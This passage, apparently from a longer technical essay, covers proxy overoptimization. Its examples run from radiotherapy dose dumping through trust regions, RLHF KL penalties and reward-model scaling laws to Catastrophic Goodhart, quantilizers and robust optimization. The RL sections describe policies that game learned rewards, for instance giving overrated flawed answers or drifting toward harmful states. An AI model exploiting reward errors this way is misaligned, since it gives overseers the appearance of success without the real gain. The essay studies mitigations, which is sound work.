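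Real plans have more beams, but the dose must still pass through other tissue to reach the target. *Development of a treatment planning protocol for prostate treatments* (2001) explains that sparing the rectum means weakening the beamlets that cross it, and that where those beamlets also pass through the target, others must be stronger to compensate. The paper reports that too tight a limit on the rectum caused unacceptable hot spots elsewhere.

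In the same work, the maximum dose was typically about 5 gray above the value the planners had entered, so they entered a maximum below the highest dose they would accept. A quadratic penalty would produce this kind of overshoot, and the planners' remedy resembles a process engineer's back-off.

Reese, Das and colleagues (2009), in *Integral dose conservation in radiotherapy*, set out to measure how far planners can redistribute dose within a patient. They hypothesized that the total dose, suitably normalized, is the same in each concentric shell of normal tissue around the target. If so, a planner can choose where in a shell the dose goes but can do little to reduce the shell's total.

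### Dose in places nobody listed

Clinicians call the result dose dumping. *The Potential for Dose Dumping in Normal Tissues with IMRT* (Reddy et al., 2008) reviewed 265 plans for 55 patients with prostate, cervical, or head and neck cancer at a New York hospital. It counted a plan as dumping dose if normal tissue received more than 85 percent of the dose prescribed for the tumour. It found this in 17 pelvic cases, with maximum doses in normal tissue from 85 to 129 percent of the prescribed dose, so some healthy tissue was getting more radiation than was prescribed for the tumour.

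The dumping was associated with beams that had to travel deep into the body, targets lying between two organs with dose limits, and beam paths that contained relatively little rectum or bladder. The last two fit the two-beam example, since limits on both sides of a target push dose towards paths without limits.

Their most direct evidence comes from a single organ, the rectum. Planners sometimes outlined only part of it, and when the rest lay in a beam's path, it received a higher dose than the outlined part. Both parts are the same tissue, so the comparison separates the effect of outlining from most other differences between organs, though the two parts do lie in different places.

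Changing the beam angles or the limits on the organs brought the excess down to 85 percent in 5 of the 17 cases. The other 12 needed what Reddy and colleagues call phantom structures, regions that match no organ and are drawn in normal tissue only so that the program will count the dose there. Running the optimizer for fewer iterations also reduced the dumping. One would expect this from the recommender example, where the last small gains in the proxy caused most of the damage.

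Plans for head-and-neck cancers had a different fault. When the outline of the target extended past the skin, even by a few millimetres, tissue along the beam received up to 220 percent of the prescribed dose with five beams and 170 percent with seven. Air absorbs very little radiation, so the program kept raising the intensity to bring the air up to the prescribed dose. The trouble came from a wrong entry in the data, which makes it closer to Dantzig's vinegar than to his bouillon. Keeping the target outline inside the body reduced the excess dose without any new limit on healthy tissue.

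A high dose on a treatment plan does not by itself show that the patient was harmed. Rosenthal and colleagues looked for harm in 160 patients treated for throat cancer at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in *Beam Path Toxicities to Non-Target Structures During Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy* (2008). Of the patients who had IMRT, 40 percent lost hair at the back of the scalp and 30 percent had headaches. Among the IMRT patients who did not have concurrent chemotherapy, 76 percent had nausea and 38 percent vomited.

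Rosenthal's group concluded that lowering the dose to specified structures means a higher dose to others along the beams, with side effects that had been uncommon under older, cruder methods. Hair loss is probably the clearest case. It was associated with scalp doses above 30 gray, and a throat tumour offers no other obvious explanation for hair loss on the back of the head. Nausea has many possible causes in these patients. The search for dose thresholds was exploratory.

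The natural response is to add the harmed structure to the list, but lists grow slowly. *Lumbosacral plexus an unattended organ at risk in irradiation of pelvic malignancies* describes a network of nerves in the pelvis that may receive more dose than expected because planners do not routinely outline it.

### Rings and hot spots

Planners can protect unlisted tissue without naming the organs in it. They do this with tuning structures, which slides from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) define as structures added just for treatment planning. The most common is a ring, a shell of tissue around the target with its own upper dose limit. Gesundheitsverbund's *How to remove hotspots outside the PTV*, a guide by hospital physicists in Vienna, describes rings about 2 centimetres thick that begin 3 millimetres outside the target. The gap keeps the ring's limit from conflicting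 too much with the dose the tumour needs. Some of the physicists check the ring early in the optimization and add a limit only if the ring's maximum dose exceeds the target's planned dose by more than 2 gray.

A ring works where Dantzig's cap on bran failed because the ring limits the harmful property itself. It applies to all tissue in the shell, whatever the organ. It doesn't limit the dose to tissue beyond the shell, so planners may add several rings or treat the whole body as a structure. *Automated VMAT planning for postoperative adjuvant treatment of advanced gastric cancer* describes a program that combines hard and soft limits. No point in the patient may exceed 105 percent of the prescribed dose, and no point in a shell 39 millimetres from the target may exceed 50 percent. The program also pursues goals, in ranked order, for shells at 3 and 18 millimetres and for the kidneys, liver,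 heart and spinal cord.

The Vienna physicists also remove hot spots after they appear, which is closer to what Dantzig did with his menus:

1. Find the point of highest dose in the finished plan.
2. Turn the region that receives at least 90 percent of the prescribed dose into a new structure.
3. Cut away the target and a margin of 3 millimetres around it.
4. Give what remains an upper limit of 90 percent, with a somewhat lower priority than the target's.
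5. Continue the same optimization.

In their prostate example, the maximum moved back inside the target and fell from 106.3 to 104.1 percent. They found the method equally useful for a head-and-neck plan with a hot spot of 130 percent between two organs they wanted to spare, the mouth and a salivary gland.

Dantzig needed a day for each correction, but a program can make them in minutes. In *Automated IMRT planning with regional optimization using planning scripts*, Xhaferllari, Wong and colleagues (2013) describe scripts that draw the rings, run the optimizer, turn each hot or cold spot into a structure with its own weight, and run the optimizer again. A head-and-neck plan took about 8 minutes instead of more than 4 hours. Their centre used the scripts for over 500 patients, although staff still adjusted most of the plans. One anal-cancer plan shown in the paper was slightly worse than the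 manual plan.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the idea further in *Automatic radiotherapy planning for deliverable plans using deep learning dose prediction*. They trained a neural network on earlier patients' plans to predict a good dose distribution. They then divided the predicted distribution into rings one gray apart and gave each ring an upper limit. For one of their two planning systems, this reduced the share of the rectum receiving at least 45 gray from about 24 to 14 percent.

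To save time, they left out the rings below 25 gray. In the plans from their other system, the share of the rectum that received at least 20 gray rose from 88.7 to 92.4 percent. This could be the usual effect of leaving a quantity out, or it could be chance, since they compared many quantities in only 22 patients and the bladder showed no significant change at the same dose.

### A blanket penalty that tightens with distance

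Drawing rings takes time, and Sonntag's group in Cologne notes that changing one shell's limit often means changing all the others. Planning systems therefore offer a single penalty on everything outside the target, the normal tissue objective. *A RapidArc planning strategy for prostate with simultaneous integrated boost* lists its settings: a distance from the target's border, a start dose, an end dose, a fall-off and a priority. The allowed dose starts high near the target and declines exponentially towards the end dose. With r for the distance from the border, r₀ for the distance at which the decline begins, and k for the fall-off, the curve is:

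allowed dose at r = end + (start − end) · e^(−k · (r − r₀))

Dose above the curve counts against the plan, multiplied by the priority. Because the curve falls, the same dose costs more the farther it lies from the tumour. With a start dose of 105 percent at 1 millimetre and an end dose of 60 percent, two choices of fall-off give these limits:

| Distance from target | Fall-off 0.05 per mm | Fall-off 0.5 per mm |
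|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 105% | 105% |
| 5 mm | 97% | 66% |
| 11 mm | 87% | 60% |
| 21 mm | 77% | 60% |

In *Normal tissue objective (NTO) tool in Eclipse treatment planning system*, Indrayani, Anam and colleagues (2022) tried seven fall-offs and six priorities with this start and end dose in plans for 15 patients with brain tumours. They measured how closely the high-dose region matched the target, with 1 as a perfect match. Plans without the objective scored 0.77, plans with the software's automatic version scored 0.92, and plans with manual settings scored 0.96. They judged a fall-off of 0.5 and a priority of 100 best. The gain over having no objective is large, but the smaller gain over the automatic version may partly come from choosing the best of 42 combinations on the same 15 patients.

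With an end dose of 60 percent, the curve allows half the prescribed dose anywhere in the body, so the spinal cord and other sensitive organs still need their own limits.

The penalty uses one curve for every direction. Sonntag, Eichner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of normal tissue objective functions in robotic radiosurgery planning*, tested the effect of this by replanning 45 brain tumours originally planned with about five shells each. The penalty did better than the shells for the brain as a whole. The volume of healthy brain receiving at least 12 gray, a common indicator of the risk of injury, fell by 5 to 14 percent, depending on the type of tumour. The clinic had made the shell plans for routine treatment and the new plans for a study, so extra care with the new plans may account for part of the difference.

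The objective did badly in a few cases, particularly where the tumour curved inward around healthy tissue. Tissue in such a hollow is close to the target on several sides, so a rule based on distance allows it a high dose. A shell drawn close to the target's surface gave the planners tighter control there. Sonntag and colleagues add that earlier studies found no settings that work best for everyone, and that results from one company's software don't carry over easily to another's, partly because the algorithm behind the objective is not public.

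Some versions leave the planner little to adjust. *Class OptimizationNormalTissueParameter*, a page of Varian's programming documentation, describes an automatic version that sets the dose fall-off from the patient's anatomy and ignores every manual setting except the priority. Varian's Ethos system, which replans treatment on the day from a new scan, has an automatic objective that planners can't adjust at all. Its designers had conventional treatments in mind, where the dose should be even across the target, but intense treatment of small lung tumours requires a very high dose at the centre and a steep drop outside.

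Gonzalez, Visak and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond conventional bounds*, worked around this with two rings, a structure covering everything more than 2 centimetres from the target, and structures that steer the highest dose to the middle. In 20 patients, the share of the tumour volume receiving at least 110 percent of the prescribed dose rose from 38 to 65 percent, as intended. The dose conformed to the target only about 2 percent better, which was not statistically significant, and the beam stayed on for about eight minutes instead of seven. The rings therefore did little to spare healthy tissue in this test.

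### What makes a blanket penalty workable here

Radiotherapy planners can penalize dose to all the tissue they have not listed because they know in advance what the harm will be. Unlisted tissue might be nerve, muscle or bowel, but the optimizer can harm it only by irradiating it. Organs differ in how much radiation they tolerate, so planners still set separate limits for those known to be sensitive. For the rest, less dose is nearly always better, so even a crude penalty moves the plan in the right direction.

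In radiotherapy planning, the tissue left over is called the "remaining volume at risk". Another set of AAPM slides lists it beside the named organs and recommends using it both to help the optimizer and to judge very late effects such as new cancers.

The harm is also measured in one unit. A planner can compare 20 gray in a muscle with 20 gray in the skin, and software can calculate both doses from the physics of the beam before treatment. Amodei and colleagues' robot has no such unit for comparing a broken vase with a shorted socket. Even in radiotherapy, a penalty on dose doesn't cover other kinds of harm. For example, longer treatments give patients more time to move, which is one reason planners watch beam time separately.

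Finally, someone reviews the plan before treatment, usually with a dose-volume histogram, a curve showing how much of a structure receives at least a given dose. Planners draw these curves for the structures they have outlined, so the histogram, like the optimizer, misses hot spots in other tissue. Piyush Agarwal's teaching slides therefore advise oncologists not to rely on it alone and to inspect the dose slice by slice, which shows hot spots even in tissue nobody outlined. If the weights were poor, the planner changes them and runs the program again, which only delays the patient's treatment.

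Inspectors catch only what they know to be harmful. Clinicians had approved the plans for the M.D. Anderson patients who lost their hair, and the dose to the scalp could have been calculated beforehand. Until Rosenthal's group matched doses to symptoms, a planner had little reason to treat 30 gray at the back of the head as a warning.

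## Trust regions: limiting how far each step may go

An optimizer usually works from a simplified model of its problem, and the model is most accurate near points already measured. A trust region is the neighbourhood of the current point within which the optimizer relies on its model. The optimizer takes the step that the model predicts is best within that region, then compares the prediction with the actual result before moving again.

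### The classical algorithm

Chen (2025), in *Lecture 24*, sets out the standard version, which also appears in *Trust-Region Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook. For a maximization problem, it runs as follows:

1. Build a simple model of the objective around the current point, using its slopes there and perhaps an estimate of its curvature.
2. Find the step that raises the model most without going further than a set radius.
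3. Evaluate the true objective at the new point and divide the actual gain by the predicted gain.
4. If this ratio is below 1/4, cut the radius to a quarter. If it is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge of the region, double the radius, up to some maximum. Otherwise leave the radius alone.
5. Accept the step if the ratio is above a threshold, which the user sets somewhere from 0 to just under 1/4. Otherwise stay put and try again.

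The pumps earn 10x − x²/2 from x megawatts, but this time there is no shortage of power, so the best x is 10. The algorithm starts at zero with a radius of 4 and a linear model.

| From | Radius | Proposed x | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 32 | 0.8 | accept, double the radius |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 48 | 16 | 0.33 | accept, keep the radius |
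| 12 | 8 | 4 | 16 | −16 | −1 | reject, cut the radius to 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | accept |

At 10 megawatts the slope is zero and the algorithm stops.

Every proposed step in the table is exactly as long as the radius. A linear model always gives this result unless its slopes are all zero, for the same reason that linear programs have optima at corners. If the region is a ball, the step ends on its surface. *An Almost Feasible Sequential Linear Programming Algorithm* (2024) uses a box instead, and there the step typically ends at a corner. So a trust region doesn't turn a corner solution into an interior one. It just brings the corner closer. (A curved model can have its best point inside the region, and the radius then stops mattering.)

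The comparison in the third step of the algorithm makes it safe. Without that comparison, and with a fixed radius of 8, the pumps would alternate between 4 and 12 megawatts forever. Chen's notes give a theorem that the search with the comparison approaches a point where the slopes are zero if the objective is smooth and cannot improve without limit, even when the model's curvature is badly wrong.

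But the comparison involves only the objective. If nobody protects the pond on Howitt's farm, an optimizer with a trust region of a tenth of an acre drains the half-acre pond in five steps instead of one. Each step passes the comparison because the income from wheat rises about as predicted. The delay gives the family some time to notice, which helps only if they look at the pond. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's revision procedure relied on such delays.

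### Small updates to a policy

In reinforcement learning, the local model is built from data on how the current policy acts. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action does than the current policy's average in the same state. It then predicts a new policy's performance by averaging these advantages over the states that the current policy visits. The prediction is accurate for very small changes to the policy but fails for larger ones, because a policy that acts differently also ends up in different states.

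To measure the size of a change, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities, where the average runs over actions drawn from one of them. It is zero when the policies are identical, and its unit is the nat. Schulman and colleagues prove that a new policy's true performance is at least:

predicted performance − C · (largest KL divergence in any state), where C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

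Here ε is the largest advantage and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε, so the penalty would allow only tiny steps. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and limits the average divergence per update to a number the designer chooses. This gives up the strict guarantee, but performance still tended to improve steadily in the paper's tests on simulated robots and Atari games. Constrained Policy Optimization, which also limits expected cost, restricts its updates in the same way.

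A simpler successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) classifies both as trust-region methods, but neither accepts or rejects an update by comparing the actual gain with the predicted gain. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) restores that test and allows for noise, since a policy's measured reward varies from run to run.

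An update with a small average divergence can still have a large effect. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a database at each step, and an update raises it to one in a thousand. The divergence is about 0.006 nats per step, within a limit of 0.01. Over a thousand steps, the chance of deleting the database rises from 0.1 percent to 63 percent.

TRPO and PPO also measure each change from a recent policy, so many small updates can take the policy arbitrarily far from where it started.

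### A tie to a fixed reference

Training from human feedback usually adds a second restraint, a penalty on the distance from a reference model that stays fixed. The reference is normally the language model as it was before reinforcement learning began. With r(y) for the reward model's score of answer y, π₀ for the reference and β for the penalty weight, the problem is:

maximize the average of r(y) under π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

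This has an exact solution. Define a new policy π* by

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*, often called the tilted policy.

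Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the same account. Korbak and Perez point out that without the penalty, training drives the model towards a degenerate distribution, the corner where all the probability is on the highest-scoring answers. The curved KL term moves the optimum into the interior, where every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability.

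How often the tilted policy gives an answer depends exponentially on the answer's score. For any two answers with scores r₁ and r₂, the ratio of their probabilities is their ratio under the reference times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), which *GARDO* (2025) writes out for image generators. Suppose β is 1, the reference gives a flawed answer one time in 10,000, and every other answer scores zero. If the reward model overrates the flawed answer by 5, its weight grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the tilted policy gives it about 1.5 percent of the time. If the error is 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the policy gives the flawed answer about 69 percent of the time.

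The second policy is only about 5.7 nats from the reference. Even a policy that always gave the flawed answer would be only 9.2 nats away, the natural logarithm of 10,000. Doubling β would bring the flawed answer's probability from 69 percent back to 1.5 percent, but it would hold back an excellent answer just as much, because the formula uses an answer's score and not its actual quality.

### How far a reward model holds up

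Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before a reward model stops being useful. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized against these proxies using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

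In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy, the curves are:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Under the first formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks, and under the second, at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

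In their tests, the KL penalty worked like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved from its starting point. At a given distance, the penalty let the policy reach higher proxy scores but did not measurably improve its gold score. They warn that this may depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve for methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

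How far a developer should let a policy move from its starting point depends on the amount of preference data behind the reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a rule from a model in which true rewards follow a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly like the square root of the smaller of log M and K, so the budget should grow with log M. Under this rule, if a developer has 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600), the budget should only about double, and the possible gain rises by about 40 percent.

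In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The square root of log M fitted the best gold scores well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, and fitted nearly as well when random noise flipped a third of the labels. But log M without the square root reached 0.990, so these data show only that returns to extra labels diminish very fast. They also found each peak by using the gold model to decide when to stop, which a developer can't do without a gold model.

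Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy, so the policy is again tied to a moving reference instead of a fixed one. Each replacement applies the tilt again, so k rounds at weight β should end where a single round at β/k would. With β = 2, the flawed answer overrated by 10 appears 1.5 percent of the time after one round and 69 percent after two. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) confirms that the proxy reward comes out about as this argument predicts. However, the true reward was significantly higher with resets than without, which fits this argument poorly. The paper attributes this to the path that training takes, which the formula for the final optimum does not describe.

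### Rare answers with enormous scores

In the example with the flawed answer, the error was 5 or 10. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what happens if some errors are far larger. The answer depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. It falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, but more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, where enormous errors are rare but still common enough to matter.

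Suppose an answer's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², so that one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy that gives such answers one time in 10,000, and otherwise copies the reference, raises its average score by at least 100, yet its divergence from the reference is less than 0.002 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed error distribution, some policy has arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the reference, while its true utility is no better than the reference's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

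The name suggests a worse outcome than the theorem proves. The policy in the example behaves exactly like the reference 9,999 times out of 10,000, so it mostly fails to improve. Whether the remaining answer is catastrophic depends on what it does, which the divergence doesn't measure.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true utility grow without limit. This is reassuring, but independence is a strong condition, and they think real reward models probably violate it.

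To see which case applies in practice, they had the language model Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings found only gibberish that the language model would almost never write. Using the best such string 1 percent of the time would add more than 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The reward models of 2024 apparently did not have heavy-tailed scores. Capping the reward would rule out heavy tails altogether, though a cap of 10 would still allow the 69 percent.

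### Regularizing the states an agent visits

A chatbot's answer is effectively a single action, but an agent that acts many times can drift. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulated insulin pump for diabetes patients, where the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One trained policy gave only slightly less insulin at each moment than the reference policy, so the two policies' action probabilities were close. But the small shortfalls added up, and the patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range.

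Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing the difference in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, which are the frequencies used in the linear program for an agent's policy. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, the average under the reference of (probability ratio − 1)². It grows much faster than KL when a policy does more of what the reference rarely does. Raising the flawed answer's probability from one in 10,000 to 1.5 percent gives a χ² divergence of about 2, and raising it to 69 percent gives about 4,700.

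They can then prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over what the reference policy does. Measure each reward in its own standard deviations under the reference. Then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

A proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees some true gain if χ² stays below about 5.3 when r is 0.9, or about 1.3 when r is 0.5. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, restates the resulting penalty weight as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that nearly all penalties on action probabilities are unable to give this kind of guarantee.

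They tested the idea in several simulated tasks. The table shows the median true reward over five runs for the best version and weight of each penalty.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
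| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, penalizing visits recovered most of the possible improvement, while penalizing actions recovered none. The pandemic policy was only slightly better than its reference policy. Choosing the best penalty weight also requires knowing the true reward, which a designer would not. Penalizing visits does not always work better. In the traffic task, a χ² penalty on states alone scored only −2.18. For chatbots, penalizing visits is the same as penalizing actions, and χ² scored 16.94 against 16.81 for KL, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

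Comparing the states two policies visit shows how similar their effects on the world are better than comparing their actions does, but it still treats all states alike. If the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that lowers the true reward by a million points, the disaster alone makes the standard deviation of the true reward about 1,000 points, so a guarantee expressed in standard deviations can still allow a great deal of harm.

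### Testing the scorer where the search goes

The learned policies so far move away from their reference during training, but a robot can also do so by searching while it acts. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations. At each moment, the planner generates 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan, scores them with a reward model learned from human preferences, and executes an average weighted towards the highest-scoring ones. A temperature setting determines how strongly the average favours them.

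In one simulated task, a robot arm has to open a drawer. The imitating policy opened it in all ten runs. Hard search, using a scorer trained on 300 pairs that one of the authors had judged, opened it in none of 20 runs, and the true return fell by 76 percent, from 898 to 216. The arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Yet this scorer agreed with 97 percent of the human judgments held back for testing, the highest figure of any scorer trained in the study. The failure seems to have come largely from the 55 pairs that the author couldn't tell apart, because a planner that compares many similar plans has to rank such pairs correctly.

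Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem because they used recorded behaviour. Another drawer scorer was 88 percent accurate on test pairs, but its scores for the planner's own candidates correlated only 0.07 with their true value.

Bakshi and Bose's remedy resembles the classical ratio test. They compare the true returns within 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates, count how often the scorer ranks a pair the same way, and use that count to estimate the spread of the scorer's errors. They prove that no reweighting can guarantee a gain if the errors vary as much across the candidates as the scores do, so in that case the planner should not search. Otherwise, a χ² rule sets how hard it should search.

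With this rule, the arm opened the drawer in all 50 runs, but its average return was 840, less than the 898 from running the imitating policy alone. The rule prevented the damage but didn't make the search worthwhile on this task, though it did help on another task with a hopping robot. Replacing half of a drawer scorer's 500 training pairs with pairs from the planner's own attempts helped more directly, raising the return under hard search from 504 to 834.

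The check must also be independent of the judgments that trained the scorer. When the person who had supplied those judgments also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10. Most learned objectives have no known true return to rank by, so rankings from people whose judgments did not train the scorer are the only check available.

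### Choosing at random from the top of ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers limit the departure from ordinary behaviour more strictly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the idea. A quantilizer starts with a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from those actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

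Dividing by q makes each surviving action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. The limit is 10 times when sampling from the top 10 percent of actions and 100 times for the top 1 percent. It holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms nobody thought to put in the utility function, for which guarantees this strong are unusual.

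The flawed answer shows what the strictness buys. Suppose it has the highest score of all, and the reference gives it one time in 10,000. Rules with the same KL divergence then treat it very differently:

| Rule | KL divergence, nats | Chance of the flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with β = 1, answer overrated by 10 | 5.7 | 69% |
| Best of 820 answers | 5.7 | 8% |
| Quantilizer, top 0.33 percent | 5.7 | 3% |
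| Quantilizer, top 10 percent | 2.3 | 0.1% |

Best-of-n does fairly well because it can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. A KL penalty limits only an average across answers, so any single answer with a large enough score can still receive a large share of the probability. The drawback of a quantilizer is that it raises the probability of brilliant answers by no larger a factor than that of disastrous ones.

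MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition also weakens the cost bound. If people cause some accident once in a million decisions, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent may cause it once in 10,000. Over a thousand decisions, the chance of at least one such accident would then be almost 10 percent.

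The bound also depends on how harmful ordinary behaviour is. Suppose people who carry a box across the room in Amodei and colleagues' example knock over the vase one time in a hundred, usually because they are hurrying. If the utility function rewards speed, those trips may be exactly the top-scoring 1 percent, and a quantilizer that picks from them knocks over the vase every time without exceeding its bound.

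## Robust optimization: planning for errors in the data

Robust optimization accepts only answers that still work when the data are wrong by up to a stated amount. Engineers call the range of data that an answer must withstand the uncertainty set. Unlike a trust region, which keeps an optimizer near points where somebody has already checked its model, robust optimization lets the optimizer search anywhere.

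A single wrong data entry put vinegar in Dantzig's computed diet. Small errors throughout the data can do similar damage, because maximization favours options whose values happen to be overestimated.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose a company compares three projects that are all worth zero. Its analysts' estimates are unbiased, but have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The company picks the project with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85 across three such estimates. On average, the chosen project will therefore fall short of its estimate by 0.85, even though each estimate was unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and argued that decision analysts had not properly understood it.

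The effect grows with the number of options. The highest estimate averages about 1.5 with 10 worthless projects, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000.

It weakens when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives these figures for three alternatives whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between true values | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment |
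|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

(The correction was needed because of a mistake in the original simulation. At a gap of 1, the 2006 paper had put the disappointment at 0.22.)

A company can overrate the winner without having chosen the wrong one. In the first row, the company is disappointed, but no other choice would have been better. *Valuing Winners* (2026) applies this distinction to randomized experiments and shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to value the winner accurately or to avoid picking a loser.

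Smith and Winkler's own remedy is a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the average for similar projects, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. Suppose the true values of similar projects average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Project A has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, and project B has an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 0.5. Multiplying each estimate by 1/(1 + error²) gives 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so B is the better choice. If the errors were equal, the correction would lower both estimates without changing their order.

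This method needs a believable account of how good such projects usually are. Robust optimization needs only a range for the errors.

### Portfolios built from noisy estimates

Investors ran into the problem early. In the 1950s Harry Markowitz proposed choosing a portfolio by maximizing its expected return minus a penalty on its variance, a method known as mean-variance optimization. The returns, variances and covariances have to be estimated, usually from past prices. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, identified the method's major problem as "its tendency to maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions." He wrote that without constraints it can do worse than dividing the money equally. He still preferred it to many ad hoc methods, and thought adjusted inputs and sensible constraints could improve it.

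A small example shows how large the effect can be. Two funds each have a standard deviation of 20 percent a year, and their correlation is 0.95. An investor maximizes expected return minus 1.5 times the variance. If d is the estimated return of the first fund minus that of the second, the best share for the first fund is:

1/2 + d/0.012

If the estimates are equal, the investor splits the money evenly. If the first fund looks better by one percentage point, the formula puts 133 percent of the money in it, and the investor raises the extra 33 percent by selling the second fund short, that is, by selling borrowed shares of it. If the second fund looks better by one point, the positions are reversed. Forty years of annual returns would leave a standard error of about one point in d, so ordinary sampling error can move the allocation from one extreme to the other.

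The number 0.012 is so small because the funds are nearly interchangeable. Swapping one for the other hardly changes the risk, so a tiny difference in estimated return justifies a large swap. If the correlation were 0.5, a one-point difference would raise the first fund's share only to 58 percent.

### Ninety linear programs with slightly wrong data

Errors in a constraint can be worse than errors in the objective because they can make the chosen plan impossible to carry out. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) describe a test on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard collection that includes real industrial problems. Many of the constraints contain coefficients like 8.598819. These presumably describe properties of some device or process, which nobody knows to seven digits.

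They assumed that simple fractions and the coefficients of equality constraints were exact, and changed the other coefficients at random by up to 0.01 percent. In 13 of the 90 programs, the original optimum then broke at least one constraint by more than half of its right-hand side.

One of the programs, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of the variables to be at least 23.387405. If the weights are off by 0.01 percent in the least favourable directions, the reported optimum falls short by about 105, or 450 percent of the required value. For errors that small to add up to 105, the terms in the sum must total at least a million in absolute size. The solver found a plan in which huge positive and negative terms cancel almost exactly, leaving about 23. Nothing in a linear program penalizes such cancellation, so this plan can still count as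 optimal.

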